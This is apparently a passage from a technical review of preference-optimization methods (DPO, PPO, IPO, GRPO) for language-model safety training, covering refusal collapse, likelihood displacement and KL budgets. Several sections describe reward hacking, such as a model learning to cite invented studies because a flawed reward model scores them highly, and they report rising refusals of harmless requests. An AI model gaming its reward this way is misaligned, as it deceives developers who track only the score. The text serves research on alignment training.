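In 2024, Xu and colleagues studied safety training with stored responses from other models. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 entries, each with two answers to a question. Annotators had recorded which answer was more helpful, which was safer, and whether each was safe. Xu and colleagues labeled the more helpful answer as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise.

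They began with Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. Evaluation models released with the dataset scored each trained model's answers for safety and helpfulness. Helpfulness is scored relative to Beaver, a model released by the dataset's creators, so a positive score means the trained model was more helpful than Beaver.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
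| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | +1.69 |
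| PPO after further SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Even the worst DPO run made this model safer, raising its share of safe answers from 41.6% to 55.4%, though it made the answers less helpful. DPO therefore improved safety less than the data allowed, whereas Razin and colleagues saw it reverse earlier safety training. Xu and colleagues do not report log-probabilities, so it is unknown whether the preferred responses lost probability.

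Xu and colleagues attribute the weak first result to the distance between Alpaca and the preference data. Fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses before DPO narrowed that distance and raised the share of safe answers by 16.4 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from a safer starting point. They also list a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with 52.1% safe answers, which is probably this model before DPO. If so, the extra fine-tuning alone had added about 10 points.

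The gains from filtering also have a simple explanation. A pair of unsafe responses marks an unsafe answer as preferred, so without such pairs, training no longer directly encourages unsafe text. Helpfulness decided the label only in pairs of safe responses. Without those pairs, DPO trained the model only for safety, and helpfulness fell from +2.46 to −2.86. Displacement could have contributed to both results, but the experiment can't separate it from these effects.

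The same filtering affected PPO differently. Removing pairs of two unsafe responses lowered its share of safe answers from 99.5% to 92.6%, while helpfulness rose from 1.69 to 5.88. Also removing pairs of two safe responses brought the share of safe answers to 94.9% but lowered helpfulness to −8.04, because the model often declined to answer. The pairs that hurt DPO's safety were useful to PPO because a reward model can learn which of two unsafe answers is worse and still give both low scores. PPO then uses that reward model to score the language model's current responses.

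With only mixed pairs left, DPO scored 95.8% on safety against PPO's 94.9%, and its answers were more helpful. The comparison is imperfect because the PPO runs apparently started from the Alpaca model and the DPO runs from the safer model, but it suggests that much of PPO's lead on the full dataset came from handling same-label pairs better. Other online methods may not share that lead, and some have produced poor safety results.

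### Foreign data and similar pairs

Both experiments suggest that pairs whose responses have the same safety label are part of the problem, but their findings about the source of the data conflict. Xu and colleagues suggest using preference data closer to what the model itself writes, and their most successful method for this was iterated DPO. In each round, the current model wrote new responses, a learned reward model labelled them, and DPO trained on the result with the latest model as the reference. The first round raised the share of safe answers to 86.7%, compared with 71.8% for stored pairs.

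Razin and colleagues did almost the same thing for one round, and refusals fell sharply. Their pairs came from the same model they then trained with DPO, so old data or data from another source cannot be the whole cause. Their run on human-labelled responses also shows that data from another source does not always cause the failure.

The two starting models differed greatly in safety. If the model in Xu and colleagues' experiment gave safe answers 52% of the time, and its two answers to each question were independent, about half of its pairs would have contained one safe and one unsafe answer. The true share would be lower because some questions are easier to answer safely than others, but probably still well above the 9% ceiling for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sampling from the model helps most when it still makes the mistakes that the labels are meant to correct.

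On this account, iterated DPO should become dangerous as it succeeds, because a safe model produces few unsafe answers to compare. But safety did not decline in the last two rounds, when nearly every pair must have contained two safe answers. The share of safe answers reached 99.7% in the second round and 99.9% in the third and fourth.

Whether two responses share a safety label is therefore too crude a test of whether training on the pair will do harm. Two safe responses can be a refusal and a careful, useful answer, which may differ a great deal in content, or two refusals of the same request that differ by only a few words. The CHES score measures this kind of similarity and fits both results better than the label does, although nobody has computed it for the SafeRLHF pairs. The learning rate may also explain the difference between the results, since Xu and colleagues used a fifth of the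 rate at which Llama's refusals collapsed.

### Whose responses to train on

The evidence for the collapse in refusals comes from two models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and about 370 training requests. Later studies with models of up to 12 billion parameters used different data and did not repeat the experiment, so they provide only indirect evidence about it. Several examine the source of the responses.

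Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first fine-tuned each model on general and safety data, then ran DPO on pairs of responses to the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, changing only where the responses came from. They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated how harmful each answer was, and a cruder test counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure. The table gives the average failure rate over the six models, so lower is safer.

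| Source of the pairs | Most harmful rating from GPT-4o | No refusal phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's own responses, ranked by a reward model | 14% | 54% |
| Responses from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 22% | 36% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| Responses from six similar models, ranked by a reward model | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54% | 77% |
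| A larger model's response over the model's own | 55% | 85% |
| Human-chosen response over the model's own | 57% | 86% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. By GPT-4o's ratings, training on a model's own responses gave the lowest failure rate for all six models. By the count of refusal phrases, though, training on responses from a pool of 11 models did as well or better every time. One Mistral model trained on the human-labelled pairs had a failure rate of 4% by GPT-4o's ratings and 90% by refusal phrases. An answer that does not refuse can still be harmless, so the fall in refusals that Razin and colleagues measured may not mean an equal rise in harm.

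The worst recipes by both measures automatically marked an outside response as preferred over the model's own. With GPT-4o's responses as y+, the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the preferred from the dispreferred responses almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues infer that the models learned surface features of the outside text instead of anything about safety. They tried to find those features by matching the average lengths of the responses, removing formatting marks and matching relevance to the prompt, but none of these changes helped much. For the pairs with human-chosen responses, one model's failure rate went from 51% to 49% with matched lengths, 60% without formatting marks and 53% with matched relevance.

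Differences in how the preference pairs were built may explain why Razin and colleagues obtained good results with responses from other models while these recipes did not. In the SORRY-Bench pairs, neither response came from the model being trained, and human raters had checked that one was a refusal and the other was not. In the worst recipes of Wang and colleagues, only y+ came from another source, and it was labeled as better solely because of that source. A model could then lower the loss by writing less like itself. Safety was best when y+ and y− were moderately easy to tell apart. Pairs that were almost impossible to tell apart also gave poorer safety, as one would expect if the responses were too similar.

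Wang and colleagues compared the recipes only with one another, not with the models before DPO, so their results do not show whether any recipe reduced safety. They also did not track the log-probability of y+. Their worst cases look more like exploitation of shortcuts in the data than the displacement caused by two near-identical refusals.

According to a developer's report, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), using human-written refusals as preferred responses had the opposite effect, making the model refuse too often, and also made it forget other abilities. These refusals were very unlikely under the fine-tuned model. Refusals that the model had written itself taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also criticizes DPO safety training for reinforcing refusals that the model would rarely produce, and builds pairs from the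 model's own samples.

That method sometimes pairs two safe responses, as did the data that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct less safe. If none of a model's samples is unsafe, the method can use an unhelpful response, such as a curt refusal, as y−. A helpful answer and a curt refusal differ far more than two refusals do, which should reduce the displacement, but training on the pair also directly discourages a refusal.

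### Safer models with less probable refusals

In other studies, models became safer even though the preferred responses became less probable. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on pairs of one safe and one harmful response. After DPO, the safe responses were less probable than in the original model, at least under the adversarial conditions where they measured this. DPO still reduced the rate of harmful answers in seven of eight cases (four adversarial tests on each model) and left it unchanged in the other.

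They attribute this to DPO's gradient shrinking as the margin grows and to the loss not penalizing responses outside the pair. Fine-tuning on safe responses alone gave a lower rate of harmful answers than DPO in five of the eight cases.

DPO also worsened performance on ordinary tasks. The share of harmless requests that Llama refused rose from 40.9% to 45.6%, and Gemma's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell from 53.6% to 47.8%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a shift towards out-of-distribution tokens may be responsible, but they did not test this separately.

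The same pattern appears in larger models. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) fine-tuned base models from eight families, most with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on Alpaca and then ran DPO on SafeRLHF data. DPO was among the best methods at avoiding harmful answers, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests and lowered the quality of their answers. The preferred responses became much less likely in Gemma-2, the model for which they plot likelihoods. The starting point and data resemble those of Xu and colleagues, who found DPO weak on safety, but the models, training settings and tests all differ.

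Cherednichenko and Klypa also tested SafeDPO, a variant that discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe and reverses those in which only the preferred response is unsafe. It too performed well on safety, but the likelihood of its preferred responses still fell markedly. These changes to the data therefore did not prevent displacement or excessive refusals.

A safety score can mislead if the model has lost the ability to answer. When Cherednichenko and Klypa lowered β to 0.01 for Llama-3.1, the quality of DPO's answers collapsed, and they judged the rate of harmful answers uninformative. Their comparison somewhat favours their own method, because they tuned its settings and left the other methods at published defaults.

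Overfitting is another proposed explanation for weak safety training, besides displacement. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this overfitting to models understanding one response in a pair better than the other. In its experiments, adjusting how strongly DPO trains on each response improved safety.

Many recent training recipes cannot settle the matter because they include a term that counteracts displacement. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies DPO with an SFT term that raises the probability of the preferred responses. That probability hardly declined, and the study did not test whether it would have declined without the term. In the experiments of Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 80% of the loss came from ordinary fine-tuning on harmless requests. This does not directly make refusals more likely, but it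 limits other changes to the model. Razin and colleagues had no such term when refusals collapsed in their experiments.

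## Offline and online training compared at equal KL divergence

The safety experiments differed in data, learning rate and length of training, as well as in whether the responses were stored or fresh. A fair comparison of offline and online training needs a common measure of how far each has moved the model. Researchers commonly use the reverse KL divergence from the reference model and treat it as a budget, so the more efficient method is the one that gives better responses at the same KL.

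### KL as a budget

The practice goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Having people judge thousands of checkpoints would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

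They compared two ways of optimizing. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and only the one with the highest proxy score counts. The other was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. If d is the square root of the reverse KL, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Gao and colleagues write α and β for the constants a and b, but their β is not the weight of the KL penalty. With both methods, the gold score rises and then falls, peaking at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The constant b shrank as the proxy grew, so optimization against a larger proxy could go further before the gold score declined.

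The KL of best-of-n is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000.

Both the rise and the later fall in gold score took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as before, so its KL stays below ln n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model produced by the last one, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. However, when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

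Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods, because a change unrelated to the reward can add KL without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a lot and add little KL. They also found that adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold score at a given KL. The penalty only made the run settle earlier on the same curve, much like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

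Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt, and the data contain M comparisons. They prove that a model with a KL of at most K cannot gain more than

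σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

in average reward. If p is 0.001 and M is 300,000, the second term in the brackets is 6.4, so a budget above 6.4 nats does not raise the limit. Ten times as much data would raise that figure only to 8.7.

The data term arises because the labels don't change the expected reward of a response that appears in no comparison, so moving probability to it gains nothing on average. This assumes that rewards are independent. They were not in the three-response example of Song and colleagues, where all three responses shared features and comparing two revealed the value of the third. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold scores. They optimized with best-of-n and a method that reweights responses by their proxy score, so the fit does not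 cover DPO.

### The same rise and fall in offline training

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar curve when they trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and SLiC. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. They fitted the reinforcement-learning law to these results, using the win rate in place of the gold score.

The reinforcement learning law's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as the law, and the best-of-n law has that same form. The data therefore support a rise and fall that depends on d, but they don't show that offline training follows the same law as reinforcement learning.

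At low β, which allows a large KL, most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model reached their best win rate within the first quarter of an epoch. After that, the win rate fell while KL kept rising. The model had not yet seen most of the pairs when the decline began, so memorizing them through repeated passes cannot explain it.

Training with the same β also led to different KL divergences across models and methods, so comparing them at equal β does not hold KL equal. The 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones and got worse almost immediately. IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO or SLiC, and with 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline.

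Length also complicates the measure, because the KL of a response is a sum over its tokens. At an average of 0.1 nats per token, the KL is 5 nats over 50 tokens and 10 over 100, so a model that writes longer responses has a higher KL even if its average per token stays the same. When Rafailov and colleagues penalized length in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the relation between KL and win rate changed, but the win rate still declined at high KL, and the penalty may have made the decline worse.

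### The same loss with stored and fresh responses

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares DPO with GRPO, an online reinforcement-learning method, at the same values of β. The model's task is to turn requests about sound into equalizer settings in a fixed format. DPO's output format broke down at low β. GRPO kept to the format better because each malformed output during training received a score of −1. This illustrates how fresh samples expose an error, but the two methods also differ in their losses and probably in the KL divergence they reached.

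Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed both differences. They used the same IPO loss throughout and changed where the responses came from. Offline training used stored pairs from public datasets. In online training, the current model generated two responses to each prompt, and a proxy preference model labeled which was better.

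Tang and colleagues used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges to relabel the stored pairs. They used the relabelled pairs both for offline training and to train the proxy, so offline and online training started from the same preferences. In the main experiments, the proxy and the language model each had 770 million parameters. Before preference training, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on both responses in every pair, so that the stored responses resembled its own.

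Their IPO loss for one pair is (m − 1/(2β))², where m is the margin, so at β = 0.1 the loss is lowest when m is 5. The main text gives the target margin as β/2, but the appendix gives 1/(2β), which also agrees with their remark that a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Tang and colleagues measured quality on 2,048 prompts as the win rate against a strong baseline, with the 11-billion-parameter model as the judge. To estimate KL, they sampled one response to each of 256 prompts and added up the exact divergence at every token. They did this at many points in training, which gave a curve of win rate against KL for each of four datasets:

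- summaries of Reddit posts
- Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues
- Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues
- conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots

Offline and online training both improved the model at first, then made it worse as KL divergence grew. At the same KL, online training generally had the higher win rate, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two.

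The setup of the comparison favored offline training. Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs that differed in learning rate, β and length, but used a single setting for online training. The offline labels also came directly from the 11-billion-parameter judge, while the online labels came from a much smaller model that imitated it.

The experiment isolates the combined effect of sampling and the proxy that labels the samples. The results are weak evidence about PPO, which differs from DPO in its loss and in many other ways. Tang and colleagues left PPO out because it is unclear how to run it on stored responses.

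### How fresh samples turn a squared loss into a KL penalty

Part of what sampling does follows from the IPO loss itself. Write ρ for ln(π / π_ref), so that the margin of a pair is m = ρ(y1) − ρ(y2), and c for the target margin. Expanding the loss gives

(m − c)² = m² − 2cm + c².

The term m² holds the model back. If both responses are independent samples from the current model, the average gradient of m² is

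2 × average of (ρ(y1) − ρ(y2)) (∇ln π(y1) − ∇ln π(y2)) = 4 × average of ρ(y) ∇ln π(y).

The cross terms vanish because ∇ln π averages to zero over a model's own responses. The remaining terms equal four times the gradient of the reverse KL. Online IPO therefore applies the KL penalty of RLHF without computing the KL divergence.

With stored responses, the average is over the dataset instead, and the cross terms need not vanish. The squared term constrains only the stored responses' log-ratios, so a response outside the data can gain probability without increasing that term. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses a similar equality to argue that methods such as DPO can enforce regularization through a weighted squared loss if their preference data are online. For reasoning tasks with stored responses, *Future Policy Approximation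 for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds a forward-KL penalty, which needs no fresh samples.

This explains how online IPO limits its KL, but not why the model should be better at the same KL, which was the result Tang and colleagues set out to understand.

### Explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training outperforms offline training because its data cover more responses. They saved every pair from an online run of 4,000 batches and trained a new model offline on the same pairs. Using the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since the starting model and every update are the same. When the pairs were in random order, training on them was little better than training on the ordinary offline data, except on the Chatbot Arena conversations, where it came much closer to online training. Light shuffling did not lower the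 win rate at a given KL divergence, but heavier shuffling did.

Both orders contain the same pairs, so the total loss and its minima are the same. The coverage theorems describe those minima, so they can't explain why the order matters. The cause must be the path that training takes, in particular whether the model is trained on responses when it is likely to generate them.

To test whether the stored responses were not good enough, Tang and colleagues had the final online model write both responses in each pair and used the 11-billion-parameter judge to label them. Offline training on these better responses barely improved on the fine-tuned starting model. In theory, the trained model should have outperformed the model that wrote the data, provided that the latter covers every possible response, but Tang and colleagues suspect that this assumption fails in practice. The squeezing effect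 may also explain the result, because the starting model would have given both responses low probability.

The proxy preference model ranked pairs of responses in its training data with 70% to 90% accuracy, while the implicit reward of offline-trained models peaked at about 70%. The proxy was also more accurate than the offline-trained models on responses from the online run, although its accuracy fell as those responses moved away from its training data. Among offline models, however, accuracy on the stored pairs had little relation to the win rate, and online models wrote better responses even though they ranked those pairs slightly worse than chance.

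That result rules out accuracy on stored pairs as a guide to quality, but leaves open whether online training does better because the proxy is accurate on fresh responses. The result from the shuffled data is evidence against this as a complete explanation, because the data carried the proxy's labels for the online responses and most of the gap remained. According to a survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), online preference optimization can expose ranking errors that fixed comparisons hide. But exposing these errors may not remove them, since none of the models that Tang and colleagues trained, online or offline, could rank its own samples significantly better than chance.

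Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with fine-tuning on the better response in each pair, which removes the downward push on y-. On the Chatbot Arena conversations, offline training then did about as well as online training, and slightly better at high KL. Online training kept its lead on the other two datasets, so the downward push can't be the whole reason for the gap.

With this loss, though, shuffling the online data did little harm, and offline training on the shuffled data matched online training. The order of the data seems to matter mainly when training also lowers the probability of y-. One explanation is that shuffling moves responses from late in the run to the beginning, when they are still very unlikely under the model, and lowering the probability of an unlikely response produces squeezing. Tang and colleagues did not test this.

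Larger models narrowed the gap but did not close it. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models of 3 and 11 billion parameters and the same proxy. On two of three datasets, the gap narrowed considerably for offline training on the shuffled online data. It narrowed much more slowly for offline training on the ordinary data. Current frontier models are much larger, so it remains uncertain whether the gap would persist at their size.

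The last experiment varied the offline data. Each pair combined responses from two of three models: the fine-tuned starting model and the online model after 800 and 4,000 steps. Pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 gave poor results despite a large difference in quality between the two responses. Pairs that included a response from the starting model did much better, about as well as the original data. Closeness to the starting model thus improved general quality, but it can't guarantee safety, because the refusals that Razin and colleagues used came from the starting model itself.

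The log-probability of the stored preferred responses fell in both the online and offline runs, though fastest offline, so likelihood displacement on stored data is not unique to offline training. An online model may be moving towards better responses that it generated and that were then labelled, but an offline model gets no feedback on the responses that become more likely.

### Why equal KL does not settle the outcome

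Within one method, KL helps predict when quality will decline. But the experiments of Tang and colleagues suggest that two models with the same KL are not necessarily equally good or equally safe. The refusal example from the beginning shows why KL alone isn't enough to compare them. The table gives the KL for each of the example's four possible results.

| Result of training | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Probability of the harmful answer |
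| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y+ gains what y- loses | 0.365 | 0.817 | 0.20 |
| y+ rises, harmful answer gains | 0.367 | 0.816 | 0.44 |
| y+ falls, other refusal gains | 0.606 | 0.996 | 0.20 |
| y+ falls, harmful answer gains | 0.606 | 0.996 | 0.64 |

The last two models have exactly the same KL, in both directions, but one gives the harmful answer more than three times as often. For the reverse KL, the calculation in both cases is

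0.15 ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.30) + 0.64 ln(0.64/0.20) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.20) ≈ 0.606.

The only difference is whether the other refusal or the harmful answer has probability 0.64, and KL divergence does not depend on a response's content.

The problem also appears without this exact match. The second model in the table is much more harmful than the first, although their KL is nearly equal. It is also more harmful than the third, although the third has a much higher reverse KL, so ranking these models by KL would not rank them by safety.

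A KL limit restricts the total amount of change, but the reward or the preference data have to determine its direction. For example, if the harmful answer starts at a probability of 0.20, a reverse KL of 0.606 allows that probability to end anywhere from zero to about 0.71.

### Small KL and large changes in rare responses

For responses that start out rare, the limit is much looser in relative terms. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from q to α and scales the others down in proportion. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if α is small but much larger than q, the reverse KL is approximately

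α ln(α/q).

If the probability of a harmful response rises from one in ten billion to one in ten thousand, the response becomes a million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001. A test with 2,048 prompts, the number Tang and colleagues used, would have an 81% chance of missing it.

Kwa and colleagues apply this to RLHF with an imperfect reward model. They ask whether a model can earn a very high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in usefulness. The answer depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

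If the reference model's probability of producing a response with reward above t is 1/t², the reward has a heavy tail. A trained model could produce such responses with probability 10/t, which would raise the average reward by at least about 10. At t = 1,000,000, its KL divergence from the reference model would be less than 0.0002 nats, and a higher t would make it even smaller. If the reference probability is instead e^(−t), a light tail, the same strategy gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats however large t becomes.

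Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some model has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If true usefulness is light-tailed and the extreme rewards come from errors, that model is no more useful than the starting model. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization brings no benefit, and the responses need not be harmful. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can make the model arbitrarily useful.

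Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. Scores from a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from Starling 7B-alpha mostly looked close to normal. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing that a policy could exploit at low KL divergence. A policy that produced the best result 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find the low-KL solutions, and that a bounded reward rules them out. Their theorem concerns an explicit reward, so it doesn't apply directly to DPO. However, the formula for the KL divergence needed to produce a response more often is a property of KL itself, so it holds for any method.

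### The chi-squared alternative

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, conclude that offline training needs a penalty that reacts more strongly to large ratios. Where reverse KL averages the logarithm of π/π_ref over the trained model's responses, the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

chi-squared divergence = ½ (average of π/π_ref − 1)

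For the response that became a million times as likely, this comes to about 50, compared with a KL of about 0.001.

The chi-squared divergence also limits errors in the reward. Suppose a learned reward has a mean squared error of ε² when comparing responses from the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove that its average error on the trained model's responses is at most of the order of √((1 + D)ε²), where D is the chi-squared divergence between the two models. Keeping D small therefore keeps the trained model to responses for which the preference data are still informative about the reward.

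The χPO method differs from DPO only in replacing ln z with z + ln z, where z = π/π_ref. Under DPO, a response's ratio z can grow exponentially with its reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the ratio can reach about e^10, or 22,000. The extra z makes the growth roughly linear, which limits the ratio to about 1 + 1/β, or 11.

An example with four responses shows the effect. The numbers below are for 1,000 comparisons and β = 0.05.

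| Response | True reward | Reward the model learns | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.99 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.0005 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.957 | 0.005 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.499 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The model is given that either B or C has a reward of 1, but not which one. About one time in seven, no comparison includes B or C, so the data don't favor the correct answer. If the model wrongly selects C, DPO puts almost all its probability on C, which is worthless. With the same error, χPO keeps its probability on A, a decent response that the data cover well.

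Both responses in the data, A and D, lose probability under DPO, so the example shows both likelihood displacement and exploitation. Both come from a reward that the model extrapolated to responses absent from the comparisons. A larger β would help DPO here, since the probability of C is only 0.13 at β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to argue that no choice of β solves the problem for DPO in general.

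They also trained Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. With longer training or a lower β, DPO deteriorates much more than χPO. However, Huang and colleagues compared the methods at equal β, and χPO stayed much closer to the reference model in KL. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is less sensitive to its settings, but not that it writes better summaries at the same KL.

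A chi-squared penalty also fails to distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer. In the refusal example, the chi-squared divergence is 0.66 whether the other refusal or the harmful answer gains probability. Any measure that depends only on how the probabilities changed would have the same problem.

### Safety at equal KL

No published comparison of offline and online training appears to measure harmful answers at equal KL divergence. Tang and colleagues come closest with their harmlessness results, for which they measured how often a preference model favoured the trained model's response over a fixed baseline's. Online training reached a higher peak win rate, but its lead was smaller than on summaries or helpfulness. The win rate does not give the share of harmful answers, because a model can win with a slightly better refusal or with a harmful answer that is less harmful than the baseline's.

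*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) measures how often models wrongly accept unsafe content. DPO and PPO had the lowest rates among the six methods it compares, which include plain fine-tuning and best-of-n sampling. This is evidence that offline training can produce a safe model, but a ranking of finished models does not show whether they had moved equally far from their starting points.

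A proper test would have to measure KL on unsafe requests separately, because KL is usually averaged over all prompts. If 1% of the prompts are unsafe and the model changes only on those, as in the worst case of the refusal example, the average KL is only 0.006. The probability of the harmful answer still rises from 20% to 64% on every unsafe request.

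## How online reinforcement learning fails

Online training depends on the accuracy of the scores it gives fresh responses. If the scores come from a learned reward model, training can exploit that model's errors. Checking answers with a program leaves much less to exploit, but correct responses can still lose probability, much as preferred responses do under DPO.

### From a wrong score to a common response

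Suppose a reward model gives one point to answers that cite an invented study and none to other answers. At first the language model invents a study in 1% of its answers, and training samples a group of five answers to each prompt. About 5% of groups then contain an invented study. When one does, that answer outscores the others, so training makes such answers more likely. As they become more common, training reinforces them more often, because 41% of groups contain at least one when the model invents studies in 10% of its answers, and nearly all do at 50%.

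The average score rises throughout training, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress, even when true quality is declining, as Gao and colleagues found it eventually does. A KL penalty eventually stops the rise, but this may happen too late. At β = 0.1, a one-point higher score for answers that cite invented studies is enough to raise their share from 1% to more than 99%.

Using several reward models doesn't remove the problem. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the average score of three reward models. On average, a response that scores 6, 0 and 0 beats one that scores 1 on all three. They argue that training quickly finds responses that fool some of the reward models but not all, and that strong disagreement among the scores shows where this can happen.

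DPO, by contrast, can raise the probability of a response that no one has sampled or scored. In the refusal example, nothing in DPO's training would lower the probability of the harmful answer after it rose from 0.20 to 0.64. In online training, almost two in three samples for that prompt would then be harmful, and an accurate reward model would give them low scores. Online training would fail this badly only if the reward model scored those samples wrongly. PPO's high safety scores in the experiments of Xu and colleagues are consistent with this account, as is its lead on code, where test cases determine the reward.

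### How GRPO scores a group

Researchers have looked for likelihood displacement in online training mainly with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. PPO uses a separate network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

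All tokens in a response share the same advantage. Training then raises their probabilities if the advantage is positive and lowers them if it is negative. As in PPO, clipping limits how far one round of updates can move the model, and most versions include a KL penalty.

For mathematics problems, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58. The total upward push on the two correct solutions is 3.46, which equals the total downward push on the six incorrect ones. The two totals are equal in any mixed group because the advantages always add up to zero. If all eight solutions are correct or all are incorrect, the rewards give no signal.

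GRPO with such rewards therefore has the same basic form as DPO, in that it raises one set of responses and lowers another by equal amounts, but it uses freshly sampled responses.

### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that fresh samples do not prevent displacement. They call it "lazy likelihood displacement" when training makes a correct response less likely, or only slightly more likely. The term is broader than likelihood displacement because it includes small gains.

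They tested three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem, and they kept only the problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. They made a single GRPO update on one problem, measured the average change in the log-probability of its correct solutions, and reset the model before the next problem. In DeepSeek-1.5B, the correct solutions to a sizeable share of the problems became less likely. In the two Qwen models, the correct solutions to many problems gained very little probability.

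Deng and colleagues then repeated the updates without the penalty on incorrect solutions. On the problems with the smallest gains, correct solutions now often gained several times as much, so the penalty was largely responsible for the small gains. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, correct solutions to some problems gained less without the penalty than with it.

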